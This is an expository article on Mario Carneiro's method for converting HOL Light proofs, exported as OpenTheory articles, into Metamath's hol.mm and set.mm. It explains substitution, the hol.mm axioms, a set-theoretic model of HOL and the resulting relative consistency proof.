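# Mario Carneiro's translation of HOL Light proofs into Metamath

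## HOL Light, Metamath and the purpose of the translation

HOL Light and Metamath are systems for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. John Harrison's HOL Light works in higher-order logic and has strong automation and a large library of analysis. Metamath, which Norman Megill (1950–2021) created, has almost no logic built in, and its main library starts from the axioms of set theory. In December 2014 Mario Carneiro (2014) posted a paper with an algorithm for converting HOL Light proofs into Metamath proofs.

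### Proof checkers and kernels

A proof checker is a program that accepts a fully written-out formal proof only if every step follows the stated rules. A proof assistant such as HOL Light also helps its user find the proof, with procedures that simplify formulas, solve arithmetic problems or search through known lemmas. These procedures take a lot of code, and users don't want to have to trust all of it. So HOL Light lets only its kernel create theorems. The kernel is a small part of the program with ten basic rules of inference. One of these rules takes the theorems "p = q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". The rest of the system has to call the kernel to get a theorem, so a bug in a simplifier may make a proof attempt fail but can't produce a false theorem.

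The kernel might still have a bug that lets it accept a false statement, or it might correctly implement rules that are themselves inconsistent. Either flaw would make every statement provable, because in classical logic everything follows from a single contradiction. Most theorems in the library would probably still be true, since mathematicians rarely derive contradictions by accident, but the fact that the kernel accepted them would no longer be a reason to think so.

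Carneiro's translation aims to address both problems, which rerunning the same kernel can't do. It is meant to provide a second checker that shares no code with the kernel, to guard against bugs, and an argument that the logic has a model inside a theory people already trust, to guard against inconsistency.

### Higher-order logic in brief

Every term in higher-order logic (HOL) has a type. The basic types are bool, for truth values, and ind, for an infinite collection of individuals. For any types α and β, there is also a type α → β of functions from α to β. A term is a variable, a constant, an application (f x, the function f applied to x) or a lambda term. The lambda term λx. x + 1 is the function that adds one to its argument. The logic is called higher-order because functions can take other functions as arguments. A formula is a term of type bool, and a property of numbers is a function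 from numbers to bool.

Theorems in HOL are sequents, written Γ ⊢ φ, where Γ is a set of hypotheses and φ is the conclusion. The specification of OpenTheory, a file format for HOL proofs, has the example { x = y, y = T } ⊢ x, which means that if x equals y and y equals "true", then x is true.

In λx. x + y, the variable x is bound, meaning it is a placeholder whose name doesn't matter. The variable y is free, so it stands for something outside the term. Two terms are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. For example, λx y. x + y is alpha-equivalent to λy x. y + x, because the renaming is consistent. It is not alpha-equivalent to λy x. x + y, which adds its arguments in the opposite order, even though the sum is the same.

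Substitution needs more care, because replacing a variable letter for letter can change what a function does. For example, λy. x is the function that returns x whatever its argument is. Replacing x by y letter for letter gives λy. y, which returns its own argument because the λy has captured the new y. Proper substitution renames the bound variable first and gives λz. y, which returns y whatever its argument is, as intended.

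Details of how HOL treats variables can break an implementation. In *Troubleshooting an article reader*, Carneiro (2014) discussed a program of his that kept failing on an OpenTheory file containing two variables named x with different types. HOL treats those as distinct variables, but his program compared only the names. Once it compared types as well, it got through the whole file. Within the hour he reported another error, at line 64,411 of the file base.art, which depended on whether alpha-equivalence permits the renaming of free variables. He had assumed the usual definition, under which it doesn't, but complained that the specification did not explain the term well.

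### From HOL Light source files to OpenTheory

HOL Light's source files are programs in the language OCaml. What HOL Light users call a proof is, as Carneiro puts it, a set of instructions for searching for a derivation. The files therefore contain no proofs in the sense above for a translator to read.

A small example from Harrison's library, which Freek Wiedijk quoted on Leslie-Hurd's OpenTheory mailing list (2015), shows the difference. The goal is to prove that some number lies between 1 and the dimension of a type. The proof is this:

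``EXISTS_TAC `1` THEN REWRITE_TAC[IN_NUMSEG; LE_REFL; DIMINDEX_GE_1]``

This line tells HOL Light to try the number 1, then rewrite the goal with three named lemmas until nothing is left to prove. It does not specify where or in what order the lemmas apply, or which kernel rules justify the rewriting. HOL Light works that out when the program runs. A translator that started from this line would have to reimplement the rewriting procedure and every other procedure that the library uses.

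OpenTheory avoids the problem by recording the derivation after HOL Light has found it. Joe Leslie-Hurd created the format so that different HOL systems could exchange proofs. To export a theorem, a user adds a few export commands to the HOL Light file and runs it. HOL Light then writes a plain text file, called an article, with one command per line. Because HOL4, ProofPower and Isabelle can also exchange proofs through the format, Carneiro's algorithm is less tied to HOL Light than the title of his paper suggests.

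An article is a program too, but for a very simple machine with no search in it. The machine has a stack, on which commands push and pop objects, and a dictionary for storing objects that the file will need again. It also keeps a set of assumptions and a set of theorems, both empty at the start. Here are the eight commands that prove x = x for a variable x of type bool:

| Command | Top of the stack afterwards |
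|---|---|
| `"x"` | the name x |
| `"bool"` | the name bool |
| `typeOp` | the type operator bool |
| `nil` | an empty list |
| `opType` | the type bool |
| `var` | the variable x of type bool |
| `varTerm` | the term x |
| `refl` | the theorem ⊢ x = x |

The `opType` command combines the top two objects on the stack, the type operator bool and its empty list of arguments, into a type. The `var` command then combines that type with the name x, which was below it on the stack. Only `refl` performs an inference. To export the result, the article would push an empty list of hypotheses and the term x = x, and then run `thm`, which adds the sequent to the set of theorems. Another command, `axiom`, introduces a sequent without proof and adds it to the assumptions.

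When the file ends, the machine discards the stack and dictionary and leaves a theory, written Γ ⊳ Δ, which means that the theorems in Δ follow from the assumptions in Γ. Both are sets of whole sequents, so this Γ is not the Γ of a single sequent. According to Leslie-Hurd, a tool that processes articles may replace any intermediate theorem as long as Γ and Δ stay the same.

### Metamath

Metamath also stores complete derivations, but it uses far less machinery to check them. Its only built-in rule is substitution, which produces a valid step by replacing the variables in an axiom or earlier theorem with expressions. For example, substituting 5 for a and 3 for b in a + b = b + a gives 5 + 3 = 3 + 5. These variables are metavariables, which stand for expressions of a given kind, such as formulas or classes. The name Metamath is short for "metavariable math".

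Metamath's introduction for beginners uses a step from the proof that 2 + 2 = 4. An earlier theorem, oveq2i, states that if A = B, then (C F A) = (C F B), where F is any operation. The proof already has 2 = (1 + 1), by the definition of 2. Substituting 2 for A, (1 + 1) for B, 2 for C and + for F in the theorem gives (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)). The stored proof specifies these substitutions, so the verifier doesn't have to find them. It only makes the substitutions and compares the resulting strings of symbols.

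Letter-for-letter replacement caused the problem with λy. x above. Metamath prevents such capture with distinct variable conditions, which forbid certain replacements. Consider the principle "if φ, then for all x, φ". This holds when φ does not depend on x. But if φ is x = 0, it becomes "if x = 0, then for all x, x = 0", which fails when x is 0. The axiom therefore requires x and φ to be distinct, and a verifier rejects any replacement for φ that contains x. As Carneiro noted, this rules out even bound occurrences of x, which would do no harm. Proper substitution is not part of the Metamath language, so a library that uses it has to derive it in smaller steps. Carneiro found this "surprisingly effective".

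Metamath's users supply the axioms as part of the input, in a text file called a database. The main database is set.mm, which builds mathematics from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation of mathematics. It has over 26,000 proofs in its main part and over 41,000 including the annexes, where contributors develop further topics. Other databases start from intuitionistic logic or Peano arithmetic. The one relevant to the translation is hol.mm, in which Carneiro stated higher-order logic as a list of Metamath axioms.

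A language this small is easy to implement. The specification takes about four pages, and Raph Levien wrote a verifier in about 300 lines of Python. As of October 2026 there were at least 24 verifiers. Five of them, in C, Java, Rust, C++ and Python, routinely check set.mm because, according to Metamath's home page, verifiers written by different people are unlikely to share the same bug. The smaller databases get less checking. According to Metamath's repository notes, only one verifier automatically checks each change to hol.mm, although readers can run the others on it.

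Metamath proofs are long because the files have no equivalent of "rewrite with these lemmas", so each proof must contain every step. Separate proof assistants help people write the steps, but HOL Light had stronger automation, and by 2014 its library contained theorems that set.mm lacked. Carneiro gives the example of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how sparse the primes are among large numbers.

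### The two aims and the two steps

Carneiro's practical purpose was to link HOL Light's automation to Metamath's simple foundations. A mathematician could find a proof with HOL Light's tools and end up with a Metamath proof from the axioms of set theory, which anyone could check without HOL Light. He also wanted to prove that HOL Light is consistent relative to ZFC, i.e. that if ZFC has no contradiction, then neither does HOL Light's logic. A relative proof is about as much as one can expect, since few mathematicians doubt that ZFC is consistent and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

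The algorithm has two steps. First, it turns an OpenTheory article into a Metamath proof from the axioms of hol.mm. The logic is still HOL at this point, and the main difficulty is reproducing alpha-equivalence and proper substitution in a language that has neither. Second, it translates the hol.mm proof into set.mm by interpreting HOL's types as sets and its functions as set-theoretic functions, and proving each hol.mm axiom as a theorem of ZFC.

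### Dates and status

Carneiro laid the groundwork quickly. In Metamath's *Theorem List for Higher-Order Logic Explorer*, about a hundred consecutive hol.mm entries, including the axioms of choice and type definition, carry his name and dates between 7 and 10 October 2014. On 13 October he told the OpenTheory list that he intended to write a translator and had drafted an axiom set that appeared sufficient. The preprint followed in December and a revised version in June 2015. The *Journal of Formalized Reasoning* published the paper, *Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath* (Carneiro 2016), on 29 January 2016.

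Carneiro seems never to have released a finished program for the translation. He describes the paper as a "roadmap" for an implementation, and when he announced the preprint on 2 January 2015 he wrote that "the implementation is still in progress". The best evidence that no release followed is *Translation to/from other languages* (2021), a thread on the Metamath mailing list in which a user asked whether anyone had seriously tried to write a translator between Metamath and an unrelated proof language. For translating OpenTheory to Metamath, Carneiro cited his paper, which he said "details a translation", and he named no program.

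Carneiro did build working tools for the opposite direction, from Metamath to HOL. Answering a question from Cris Perdue (2019) in *Translation from MM0 / MM to HOL*, he gave the commands for the translation and explained how his software exported the result to OpenTheory and to Lean, another proof assistant. His closest program to a converter in the original direction is *hz to mm0*, which takes proofs in Common HOL, a different exchange format. It was meant to translate them into Metamath Zero, his later proof language, starting with Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Carneiro labelled it "work in progress". He created the repository in July 2021, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no changes after 31 August of that year as of its last check in February 2024.

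## Expressing the rules of higher-order logic in Metamath

The first step of the algorithm, from OpenTheory to hol.mm, has to reproduce rules that depend on operations Metamath lacks. These rules combine sets of hypotheses, test whether a variable is free in a term, and rename bound variables during substitutions and comparisons. Carneiro had to build these operations into the axioms of hol.mm and the proofs that use those axioms.

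### Hypotheses as a single term

Carneiro replaces the set of hypotheses in a sequent with a single formula. He builds it with an operation called the context conjunction, which joins two formulas φ and ψ into (φ, ψ). Nested conjunctions represent longer lists of hypotheses, and the constant ⊤ ("true") represents the empty set. For example, the sequent {x = y, y = ⊤} ⊢ x becomes (x = y, y = ⊤) ⊢ x.

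The context conjunction means the same as "and", and hol.mm eventually proves that (φ ∧ ψ) = (φ, ψ). But hol.mm couldn't start with ∧, because HOL defines ∧ in terms of equality and functions, and reasoning from that definition already requires hypotheses.

Eight axioms govern contexts. Two of them, `wtru` and `wct`, state that ⊤ and (R, S) have type bool. The others are these:

- `id`: R ⊢ R
- `trud`: R ⊢ ⊤
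- `simpl`: (R, S) ⊢ R
- `simpr`: (R, S) ⊢ S
- `syl`: from R ⊢ S and S ⊢ T, infer R ⊢ T
- `jca`: from R ⊢ S and R ⊢ T, infer R ⊢ (S, T)

The rules `simpl`, `simpr` and `syl` are enough to imitate a union of sets. OpenTheory's rule `eqMp` takes Γ ⊢ φ = ψ and Δ ⊢ φ and returns Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ ψ, but the hol.mm version, `eqmp`, requires the same context in both premises. Given R ⊢ A = B and S ⊢ A, the translator uses `simpl` and `syl` to turn the first into (R, S) ⊢ A = B, and `simpr` and `syl` to turn the second into (R, S) ⊢ A. Then `eqmp` gives (R, S) ⊢ B.

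### Types, vars and terms

In OpenTheory, the same variable x can follow a λ in one place and give way to a term in another. This doesn't work with direct substitution, since replacing x by 5 in λx. x would give λ5. 5, which is meaningless. So hol.mm has three kinds of variables:

- Type variables, written α, β and so on, stand for types.
- Vars, written x, y and so on, can follow a λ. Metamath can replace them only with other vars.
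- Term variables, written A, B and so on, can't follow a λ. Metamath can replace them with any term.

A var has no type of its own, so a term must give the type as well, as in xᵅ. (The types are left out below where they are clear.)

OpenTheory treats xᵅ and xᵝ as different variables, so λxᵝ. λxᵅ. xᵝ is a function that takes two arguments and returns the first. In hol.mm both variables are the same var x, and the inner λ binds it whatever its type, so translating the term directly would change its meaning. Carneiro therefore assumes that preprocessing has renamed variables so that no name appears with two types in one theorem.

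### "Not free in" as an equation

OpenTheory's rule `absThm` takes Γ ⊢ t = u and returns Γ ⊢ (λv. t) = (λv. u), provided that v is not free in Γ. A distinct variable condition is too strict for this, since it also forbids bound occurrences of v. Carneiro's solution is to express "x is not free in A" as an equation that hol.mm can prove:

(λx. A) y = A

In the equation (λx. A) y = A, y is a fresh variable. Applying λx. A to y gives A with y in place of x. If the result always equals A, then A doesn't depend on x. The equation holds when A is λx. x, where x is bound, but fails when A is x, because (λx. x) y is y, which need not equal x. Carneiro abbreviates the claim that the equation is provable as NF(x, A).

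Four axioms produce equations of this form:

| Axiom | Equation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `ax-17` | (λx. A) B = A | x does not occur in A |
| `hbl1` | (λx. λx. A) B = (λx. A) | none |
| `distrc` | (λx. F A) B = ((λx. F) B) ((λx. A) B) | none |
| `distrl` | (λx. λy. A) B = λy. ((λx. A) B) | y differs from x and does not occur in B |

A proof of NF(x, A) starts from the smallest parts of A. `ax-17` covers parts in which x doesn't occur, and `hbl1` covers parts that bind x. `distrc` then extends the result to applications, and `distrl` extends it to lambda terms that bind other variables.

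The equation holds for some terms that fail the syntactic test. For example, x is free in x = x, but the equation still holds because x = x is true for every x. Metamath's theorem hbth covers provable formulas in general. The difference is harmless because substitution requires only that the term's value not depend on x. The set.mm library uses a similar principle, "if φ, then for all x, φ", and hol.mm contains a proof that Carneiro's equation implies it.

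### Substitution by proof

The axiom `inst` does the work of substitution. It takes a theorem R ⊢ A and returns S ⊢ B, provided that the proof has already established four things:

- x = C ⊢ A = B
- x = C ⊢ R = S
- NF(x, B)
- NF(x, S)

The rule works because R ⊢ A holds for every x, including an x equal to C. In that case A equals B and R equals S, so S ⊢ B. Since neither B nor S depends on x, the conclusion holds in general. The translator substitutes C for x in A, and the proof justifies the result by deriving x = C ⊢ A = B, so the verifier never has to compute the substitution.

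This reasoning assumes that some x equals C, which may be false if C contains x. Neither Carneiro's list of axioms nor Metamath's *Axiom ax-inst* requires that C not contain x; *ax-inst* only restricts the fresh variable y. Without such a condition, the rule is unsound. For example, if x is a truth value and C is ¬x, the assumption x = ¬x is contradictory, so one can prove ⊤ = ⊥ from it, where ⊥ is "false". If A is ⊤, B is ⊥ and both contexts are ⊤, `inst` then derives ⊤ ⊢ ⊥ from the theorem ⊤ ⊢ ⊤. The algorithm calls `inst` only when C does not contain x, so adding the condition would not affect the translation.

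### Fourteen rules and twenty-three axioms

Carneiro counts 23 axioms in hol.mm and 14 rules in OpenTheory, although his table lists only 13 of the OpenTheory rules. He calls the comparison "deceptive" because the OpenTheory rules rely on definitions outside the table. He defines alpha-equivalence in five cases and proper substitution in four, one of which requires choosing a new variable name. Every OpenTheory checker must implement both correctly. Leslie-Hurd added a description of alpha-equivalence to the format's specification only after Carneiro complained.

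Carneiro attaches conditions to only three hol.mm axioms (`leq`, `ax-17` and `distrl`), and all of them are distinct variable conditions, which every Metamath verifier already checks. But the proofs are longer, because a substitution that takes one step in OpenTheory takes a series of steps that grows with the size of the term.

The published database differs slightly from the list of 23. In Metamath's *Higher-Order Logic Explorer Theorem List*, `wtru` is a theorem and there are several extra axioms about types. Under one of them, if R ⊢ A is a theorem, then R has type bool. This adds no real strength, since every rule that produces R ⊢ A already ensures that R and A have type bool, but it saves many hypotheses.

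### The map F and four lemmas

Carneiro defines a map F from OpenTheory expressions to hol.mm expressions to state precisely what the translation achieves. F leaves constants and type variables as they are, writes each variable as a var with its type, and translates applications, lambda terms and function types part by part. It turns a set of hypotheses {φ₁, φ₂, φ₃} into the nested context ((F(φ₁), F(φ₂)), F(φ₃)). The order of the hypotheses doesn't matter, because reordering a context gives an equivalent one. Metamath requires every symbol to be declared before its first use, so F also declares any new names.

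Theorem 2.1 states that whenever OpenTheory can derive a sequent Γ ⊢ φ, one can derive its translation, F(Γ ⊢ φ), from hol.mm plus some definitions. These definitions are conservative, meaning that they add no new theorems in the original vocabulary. The proof uses four lemmas, each of which also describes how to construct the Metamath steps.

By Lemma 2.1, a context proves each of its members. To extract ψ from ((φ, ψ), χ), the translator uses `simpl` to get (φ, ψ), then `simpr` to get ψ, and joins the two steps with `syl`.

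**Lemma 2.2** supplies what `inst` needs. If A does not contain x, and C is the result of properly substituting A for x in B, then x = A ⊢ B = C is provable and x is not free in C. The proof goes through B piece by piece:

- If x does not occur in B, nothing changes. `refl` gives B = B, and a small theorem called `a1i` adds the context x = A.
- If B is x itself, the goal is x = A ⊢ x = A, which is an instance of `id`.
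- If B is an application, the translator handles its two parts separately and joins the results with `ceq`, which says that equal functions applied to equal arguments give equal results.
- If B starts with λx, then x is already bound and nothing changes.
- If B starts with λy for some other y, the translator handles the body and then applies `leq`, which takes R ⊢ A = B and returns R ⊢ (λy. A) = (λy. B) if y does not occur in R. If A contains y, it must rename the bound y first.

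By Lemma 2.3, alpha-equivalent terms are provably equal. The proof is similar, and uses Lemma 2.2 where two bound variables have different names. Lemma 2.4 follows from Lemma 2.3 and lets the translator replace either side of a sequent with an alpha-equivalent term.

### A worked substitution

The last case of Lemma 2.2 covers the example from the introduction to higher-order logic, where substituting y for x in λy. x must give λz. y. All three variables have type α. The goal is x = y ⊢ (λy. x) = (λz. y), and the proof is this:

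| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊤ ⊢ x = x | `refl` |
| 2 | y = z ⊢ x = x | `a1i`, from line 1 |
| 3 | ⊤ ⊢ (λy. x) = (λz. x) | `cbv`, from line 2 |
| 4 | x = y ⊢ (λy. x) = (λz. x) | `a1i`, from line 3 |
| 5 | x = y ⊢ x = y | `id` |
| 6 | x = y ⊢ (λz. x) = (λz. y) | `leq`, from line 5 |
| 7 | x = y ⊢ (λy. x) = (λz. y) | `eqtri`, from lines 4 and 6 |

A full Metamath proof also has steps for the types. `wv` gives each variable its type, and `weq` and `wc` show that the equations x = y and y = z have type bool.

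Lines 1 to 3 rename the bound variable. The theorem `cbv` takes y = z ⊢ A = B and returns (λy. A) = (λz. B), provided z does not occur in A and y does not occur in B. Here A and B are both x. Lines 5 and 6 substitute inside the renamed function, and `eqtri`, the transitivity of equality, combines the two resulting equations.

Without the renaming, one would have to apply `leq` to line 5 with λy instead of λz. That would give (λy. x) = (λy. y), which is the capture error. The distinct variable condition on `leq` forbids this step because y occurs in the context x = y.

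Lemma 2.2 also promises NF(x, λz. y). With w as the fresh variable, the steps are:

1. `ax-17` gives (λx. y) w = y.
2. `distrl` gives (λx. λz. y) w = λz. ((λx. y) w).
3. `leq`, applied to step 1, gives λz. ((λx. y) w) = λz. y.
4. `eqtri` joins steps 2 and 3 to give (λx. λz. y) w = λz. y.

`ax-17` alone would be enough in this example, because x does not occur in λz. y. The longer route also works when the term contains a bound x.

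### Why renaming needs extensionality

In OpenTheory, line 3 needs no extra work because λy. x and λz. x are alpha-equivalent. In hol.mm, it requires `eta`, an axiom outside the list of 23. `eta` is the translation of HOL's axiom of extensionality, under which λp. (F p) = F for any function F.

To see why, let p be a fresh variable. `ax-17` gives (λy. x) p = x and (λz. x) p = x, so the two functions agree on p. `leq` then gives λp. ((λy. x) p) = λp. ((λz. x) p), and `eta` removes the outer λp from both sides. Metamath's proof of `cbvf`, the general result behind `cbv`, ends the same way after 42 steps, many of which only establish types.

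Carneiro states that `cbv` "(provably)" requires `eta`, but he doesn't include the proof. If so, the 23 axioms alone can't reproduce OpenTheory's basic rules, and a translated proof may depend on `eta` even if the original never used extensionality. This would matter to someone who wanted to know which axioms a theorem needs, but not for translating HOL Light, which assumes extensionality anyway.

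### Converting the rules

The translated contexts often contain extra or repeated hypotheses, and bound variables may have different names from those in the article. Carneiro therefore proves a more general result, Theorem 2.2, which implies Theorem 2.1. It covers any hol.mm sequent A ⊢ B in which B matches φ up to alpha-equivalence and A includes every hypothesis in Γ. The proof is by induction on the length of the OpenTheory derivation, with a case for each possible last rule.

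Most rules have a direct equivalent:

| OpenTheory | hol.mm | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `varTerm`, `absTerm`, `appTerm` | `wv`, `wl`, `wc` | the types of variables, lambda terms and applications |
| `refl` | `refl` | t = t |
| `eqMp` | `eqmp` | from φ = ψ and φ, infer ψ |
| `appThm` | `ceq` | from f = g and x = y, infer f x = g y |
| `deductAntisym` | `ded` | if φ and ψ each follow from the other, infer φ = ψ |
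| extensionality, choice, infinity | `eta`, `ac`, `inf` | the three further axioms of HOL |

After each of these steps, Lemma 2.4 renames bound variables where necessary. The rule `assume`, which gives {φ} ⊢ φ, becomes an application of Lemma 2.1.

`absThm` is like `leq`, but also allows v to occur as a bound variable in the hypotheses. If the hypothesis is f = (λv. v), for example, `leq` doesn't apply directly, so the translator uses Lemma 2.4 to change the hypothesis to f = (λw. w), applies `leq`, and then changes it back.

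`subst` can replace several variables at once, while `inst` replaces one at a time. To swap x and y in f x y, the translator cannot start by replacing x with y, because that gives f y y, where the two variables are indistinguishable. It first replaces x with a fresh variable u and y with a fresh variable v, giving f u v, and then replaces u with y and v with x, giving f y x. Using fresh variables also guarantees that no replacement term contains the variable it replaces, as Lemma 2.2 requires. Type variables can be substituted directly because no λ binds them.

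**`betaConv`** evaluates a function at an argument, so that (λv. t) u equals t with u substituted for v. The hol.mm axiom `beta` covers only the case where the argument is the bound variable itself, (λx. A) x = A, and `inst` does the rest. For example, `beta` gives

(λx. λy. x) x = (λy. x)

The translator now substitutes y for x. On the left, λx. λy. x stays the same because x is bound in it, and the argument x becomes y. On the right, line 7 of the worked example supplies the change from λy. x to λz. y. `ceq` combines these into a proof that, if x = y, the old equation equals the new one. `hbl1`, `ax-17` and `distrc` show that x is not free in the new equation, and `inst` gives

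(λx. λy. x) y = (λz. y)

Metamath's *Theorem cl* carries out this process in one step. From x = C ⊢ A = B, where x occurs in neither B nor C, it derives (λx. A) C = B. Line 7 supplies the premise. The theorem doesn't depend on `eta`, which this example needs only for the renaming in line 3.

### Definitions

The two remaining OpenTheory rules are `defineConst`, which introduces a new constant c with the theorem c = t, and `defineTypeOp`, which introduces a new type. Metamath has no special construct for definitions, so the translator adds the results of both rules as axioms.

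One axiom, ⊤ ⊢ c = t, is enough to define a constant c. The type of c follows from a general axiom, `eqtypri`, by which A has type α if A = B and B has type α.

A new type consists of the members of an existing type that have some property. For example, one can define a type of positive numbers from the natural numbers. OpenTheory first requires a proof that at least one object has the property, for instance that 1 is positive, because HOL types can't be empty. It then supplies a function `rep` from the new type to the old one and a function `abs` in the other direction. These satisfy abs (rep a) = a for every a in the new type, and rep (abs r) = r for a natural number r exactly when r is positive. In hol.mm, a single new axiom declares the type, and these facts follow from that declaration and the proof that the type is not empty, by a general axiom called `typedef`.

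The verifier treats these additions like any other axiom. It doesn't check that a constant is absent from its own definition, so it would accept the contradictory definition c = ¬c. It also doesn't check that a new type lists all the type variables its definition uses. Carneiro argues that if the original article followed OpenTheory's rules, the translated definitions are conservative for the same reasons, but a separate tool has to confirm this. In *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2019) gave the amount of such checking done outside the verifier as one reason for designing a new language.

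## Interpreting higher-order logic in set theory, and what must still be trusted

After the first step, a HOL Light proof still depends on the hol.mm axioms, which someone who doubts higher-order logic has no reason to accept. In the second step, Carneiro therefore builds a model of HOL inside set theory. He assigns a set to every type and term, and a statement about sets to every sequent, so that each hol.mm axiom becomes a theorem of ZFC.

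### Types as sets

Set theory builds sets in stages. V₀ is the empty set, and each of V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on is the set of all subsets of the stage before it. V_ω is the union of these finite stages. V_{ω+1} is then the set of all subsets of V_ω, V_{ω+2} is the set of all subsets of V_{ω+1}, and so on. V_{ω+ω} is the union of all these stages. V_{ω+ω} contains the natural numbers, the real numbers and the functions on them, and is still an ordinary set.

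Carneiro represents a type by a base set, which must belong to V_{ω+ω}, together with one chosen member of it, the witness. The witness guarantees that the base set isn't empty. The rest of the translation is mostly what one would expect:

| HOL | Set theory |
|---|---|
| bool | {0, 1}, with witness 1 |
| ind | the set ω of natural numbers, with witness 0 |
| α → β | all functions from the base set of α to that of β; the witness is the constant function that returns β's witness |
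| ⊤ | 1 |
| F A | the value of the function F at A |
| λx. A, with x of type α | the function that takes each x in α's base set to A |
| = at type α | the function that takes x and then y, and returns 1 if they are the same set and 0 otherwise |
| A has type α | A belongs to α's base set |
| A ⊢ B | if A = 1, then B = 1 (plus a condition on choice, explained below) |

A set.mm variable ranges over all sets, while a HOL variable ranges over one type. Carneiro therefore translates a variable x of type α as "x if x is in α's base set, and otherwise α's witness", so the translated term always has a value of the right type. For example, if x has type bool but its value in set.mm is 7, the translated term has the value 1.

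A user-defined type becomes a subset of an existing base set. If the new type is the positive numbers, for example, `rep` returns its argument unchanged. `abs` also returns positive numbers unchanged, but it sends 0 to the witness of the new type.

HOL can keep forming larger types, such as ind → bool and (ind → bool) → bool, so one has to check that they all stay inside V_{ω+ω}. The rank of a set is the first stage that contains all its members, so ω has rank ω. A set belongs to V_{ω+ω} if its rank is below ω+ω. Suppose the base sets of α and β have rank at most r, and take x from one and y from the other:

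1. Set theory encodes the ordered pair (x, y) as {{x}, {x, y}}. The sets {x} and {x, y} have rank at most r, so the pair has rank at most r + 1.
2. A function is a set of such pairs, so its rank is at most r + 2.
3. The set of all functions from α to β therefore has rank at most r + 3.

This gives ind → bool a rank of at most ω+3 and (ind → bool) → bool a rank of at most ω+6. A HOL type is a finite expression, so the rank goes up by 3 only finitely many times and never reaches ω+ω. Defined types don't raise the rank, since they are subsets of existing types.

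### One choice operator for every type

HOL has a constant ε, the choice operator. If some object has the property p, then ε p is an object with that property. The axiom `ac` states this as "if p x, then p (ε p)".

The axiom of choice in ZFC is weaker than HOL's ε, which is one fixed operator that works at every type. Under the axiom, for any set of non-empty sets there is a function that picks a member from each, but the function is not specified, and different sets may need different functions. Because the HOL types all fit in V_{ω+ω}, a single use of the axiom gives a function that chooses from every non-empty set HOL needs. ZFC could not provide such an operator if the types were spread over the whole universe of sets.

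At type α, the translated ε takes a function f from α's base set to {0, 1}. If f is 0 everywhere, it returns α's witness. Otherwise it collects every x with f(x) = 1 and applies the choice function to that set. (The paper's formula has f running from {0, 1} to the base set, which must be a slip.)

The type bool → bool is small enough to write out. It has four functions, and ε at type bool can take any of them as its argument:

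| Function f | f(0) | f(1) | Where f is 1 | ε f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always false | 0 | 0 | nowhere | 1, the witness |
| identity | 0 | 1 | {1} | 1 |
| negation | 1 | 0 | {0} | 0 |
| always true | 1 | 1 | {0, 1} | 0 or 1, depending on the choice function |

Applied to negation, ε returns 0, the only truth value whose negation is true. No truth value satisfies the always-false function, but the model must still return a value, so ε falls back on the witness. HOL can't prove that this value is 1, because `ac` only constrains ε for properties that something has.

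Every translated sequent also carries a hypothesis about ε, which Carneiro writes Ch(ε): either ε is a choice function on V_{ω+ω}, or no such function exists. The second alternative keeps the ZFC axiom of choice out of proofs that don't need it. If the hypothesis were just "ε is a choice function", then removing it at the end of a proof would require showing that a choice function exists, even for a theorem about adding two numbers. With the second alternative, one can prove without the axiom of choice that some ε satisfies Ch(ε), by taking a choice function if there is one and any set, such as the empty set, otherwise. Only the translation of `ac` needs the axiom, to rule out the case where no choice function exists.

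The witnesses serve the same purpose. Without them, Carneiro would have had to use ε to find a default value for each variable, and nearly every proof would have depended on the axiom of choice.

HOL Light proofs may benefit less from this than one might hope, because HOL Light derives the law of excluded middle ("p or not p") from ε. Carneiro called this kind of derivation "rather overkill" on Leslie-Hurd's OpenTheory list. A converter could avoid the derivation by proving excluded middle directly in the model, where bool has only two members.

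### Theorem 3.1 and relative consistency

By Theorem 3.1, if A ⊢ B is derivable in hol.mm, then its translation is provable in set.mm. If neither A nor B contains ε, the hypothesis Ch(ε) can also be dropped, leaving "if A = 1, then B = 1".

In the proof, Carneiro goes through the axioms of hol.mm one at a time, spending about a line on each and often just naming the set.mm theorem that justifies it. `eta` holds because a set-theoretic function is determined by its values. HOL's axiom of infinity requires a function on ind that is one-to-one but misses some value, and x + 1 on the natural numbers is such a function because it misses 0. Once set.mm contains all the translated axioms as theorems, each step of a hol.mm proof becomes one step citing the matching theorem, so the second translation doesn't make proofs longer.

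The theorem does need the condition missing from `inst`, since no model can make ⊤ ⊢ ⊥ true.

Relative consistency follows quickly. Suppose someone found a HOL proof of ⊥ with no hypotheses:

1. The translation from OpenTheory would turn it into a hol.mm proof of ⊤ ⊢ ⊥.
2. In the model, ⊤ is 1 and ⊥ is 0, so Theorem 3.1 would give a set.mm proof of "if 1 = 1, then 0 = 1".
3. Since 1 = 1, set.mm would prove 0 = 1.

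But 0 is the empty set and 1 is {0}, which has a member, so ZFC also proves that they differ. A contradiction in HOL would therefore produce a contradiction in ZFC, so HOL is consistent if ZFC is.

### How much set theory HOL needs

The argument doesn't work in the other direction, because ZFC is much stronger than HOL. When Carneiro announced his preprint in January 2015, he was already thinking about how to translate Metamath proofs into HOL. His first idea was to add an axiom making ind large enough to hold a model of ZFC. Leslie-Hurd thought it would be even better to translate the proofs without new axioms.

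Carneiro guessed that this might work for Zermelo set theory, a weaker system that lacks ZFC's axiom of replacement. Each proof forms power sets (sets of all subsets) only finitely many times, so perhaps a large enough HOL type could stand in for the universe of sets.

Roger Bishop Jones, replying on the list, said this couldn't succeed. HOL has the same consistency strength as Mac Lane set theory, which is strictly weaker than Zermelo's. Zermelo set theory can prove that HOL is consistent, so if HOL could reproduce all of Zermelo's proofs, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Cody Roux explained how the two set theories differ. Both let you form the set of members of A that satisfy some formula, but in Mac Lane's version the formula can't quantify over all sets.

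The next day Carneiro saw that his plan was flawed because it turned "for all sets" into "for all members of one large type", which can change whether a formula is true. His example was the statement that ω exists and that for every set there is another of higher rank. This is true in V_{ω+ω} but false in any single type, however large. Translating Zermelo set theory into HOL would require a stronger axiom of infinity, as Jones had suggested, and translating ZFC would require still more.

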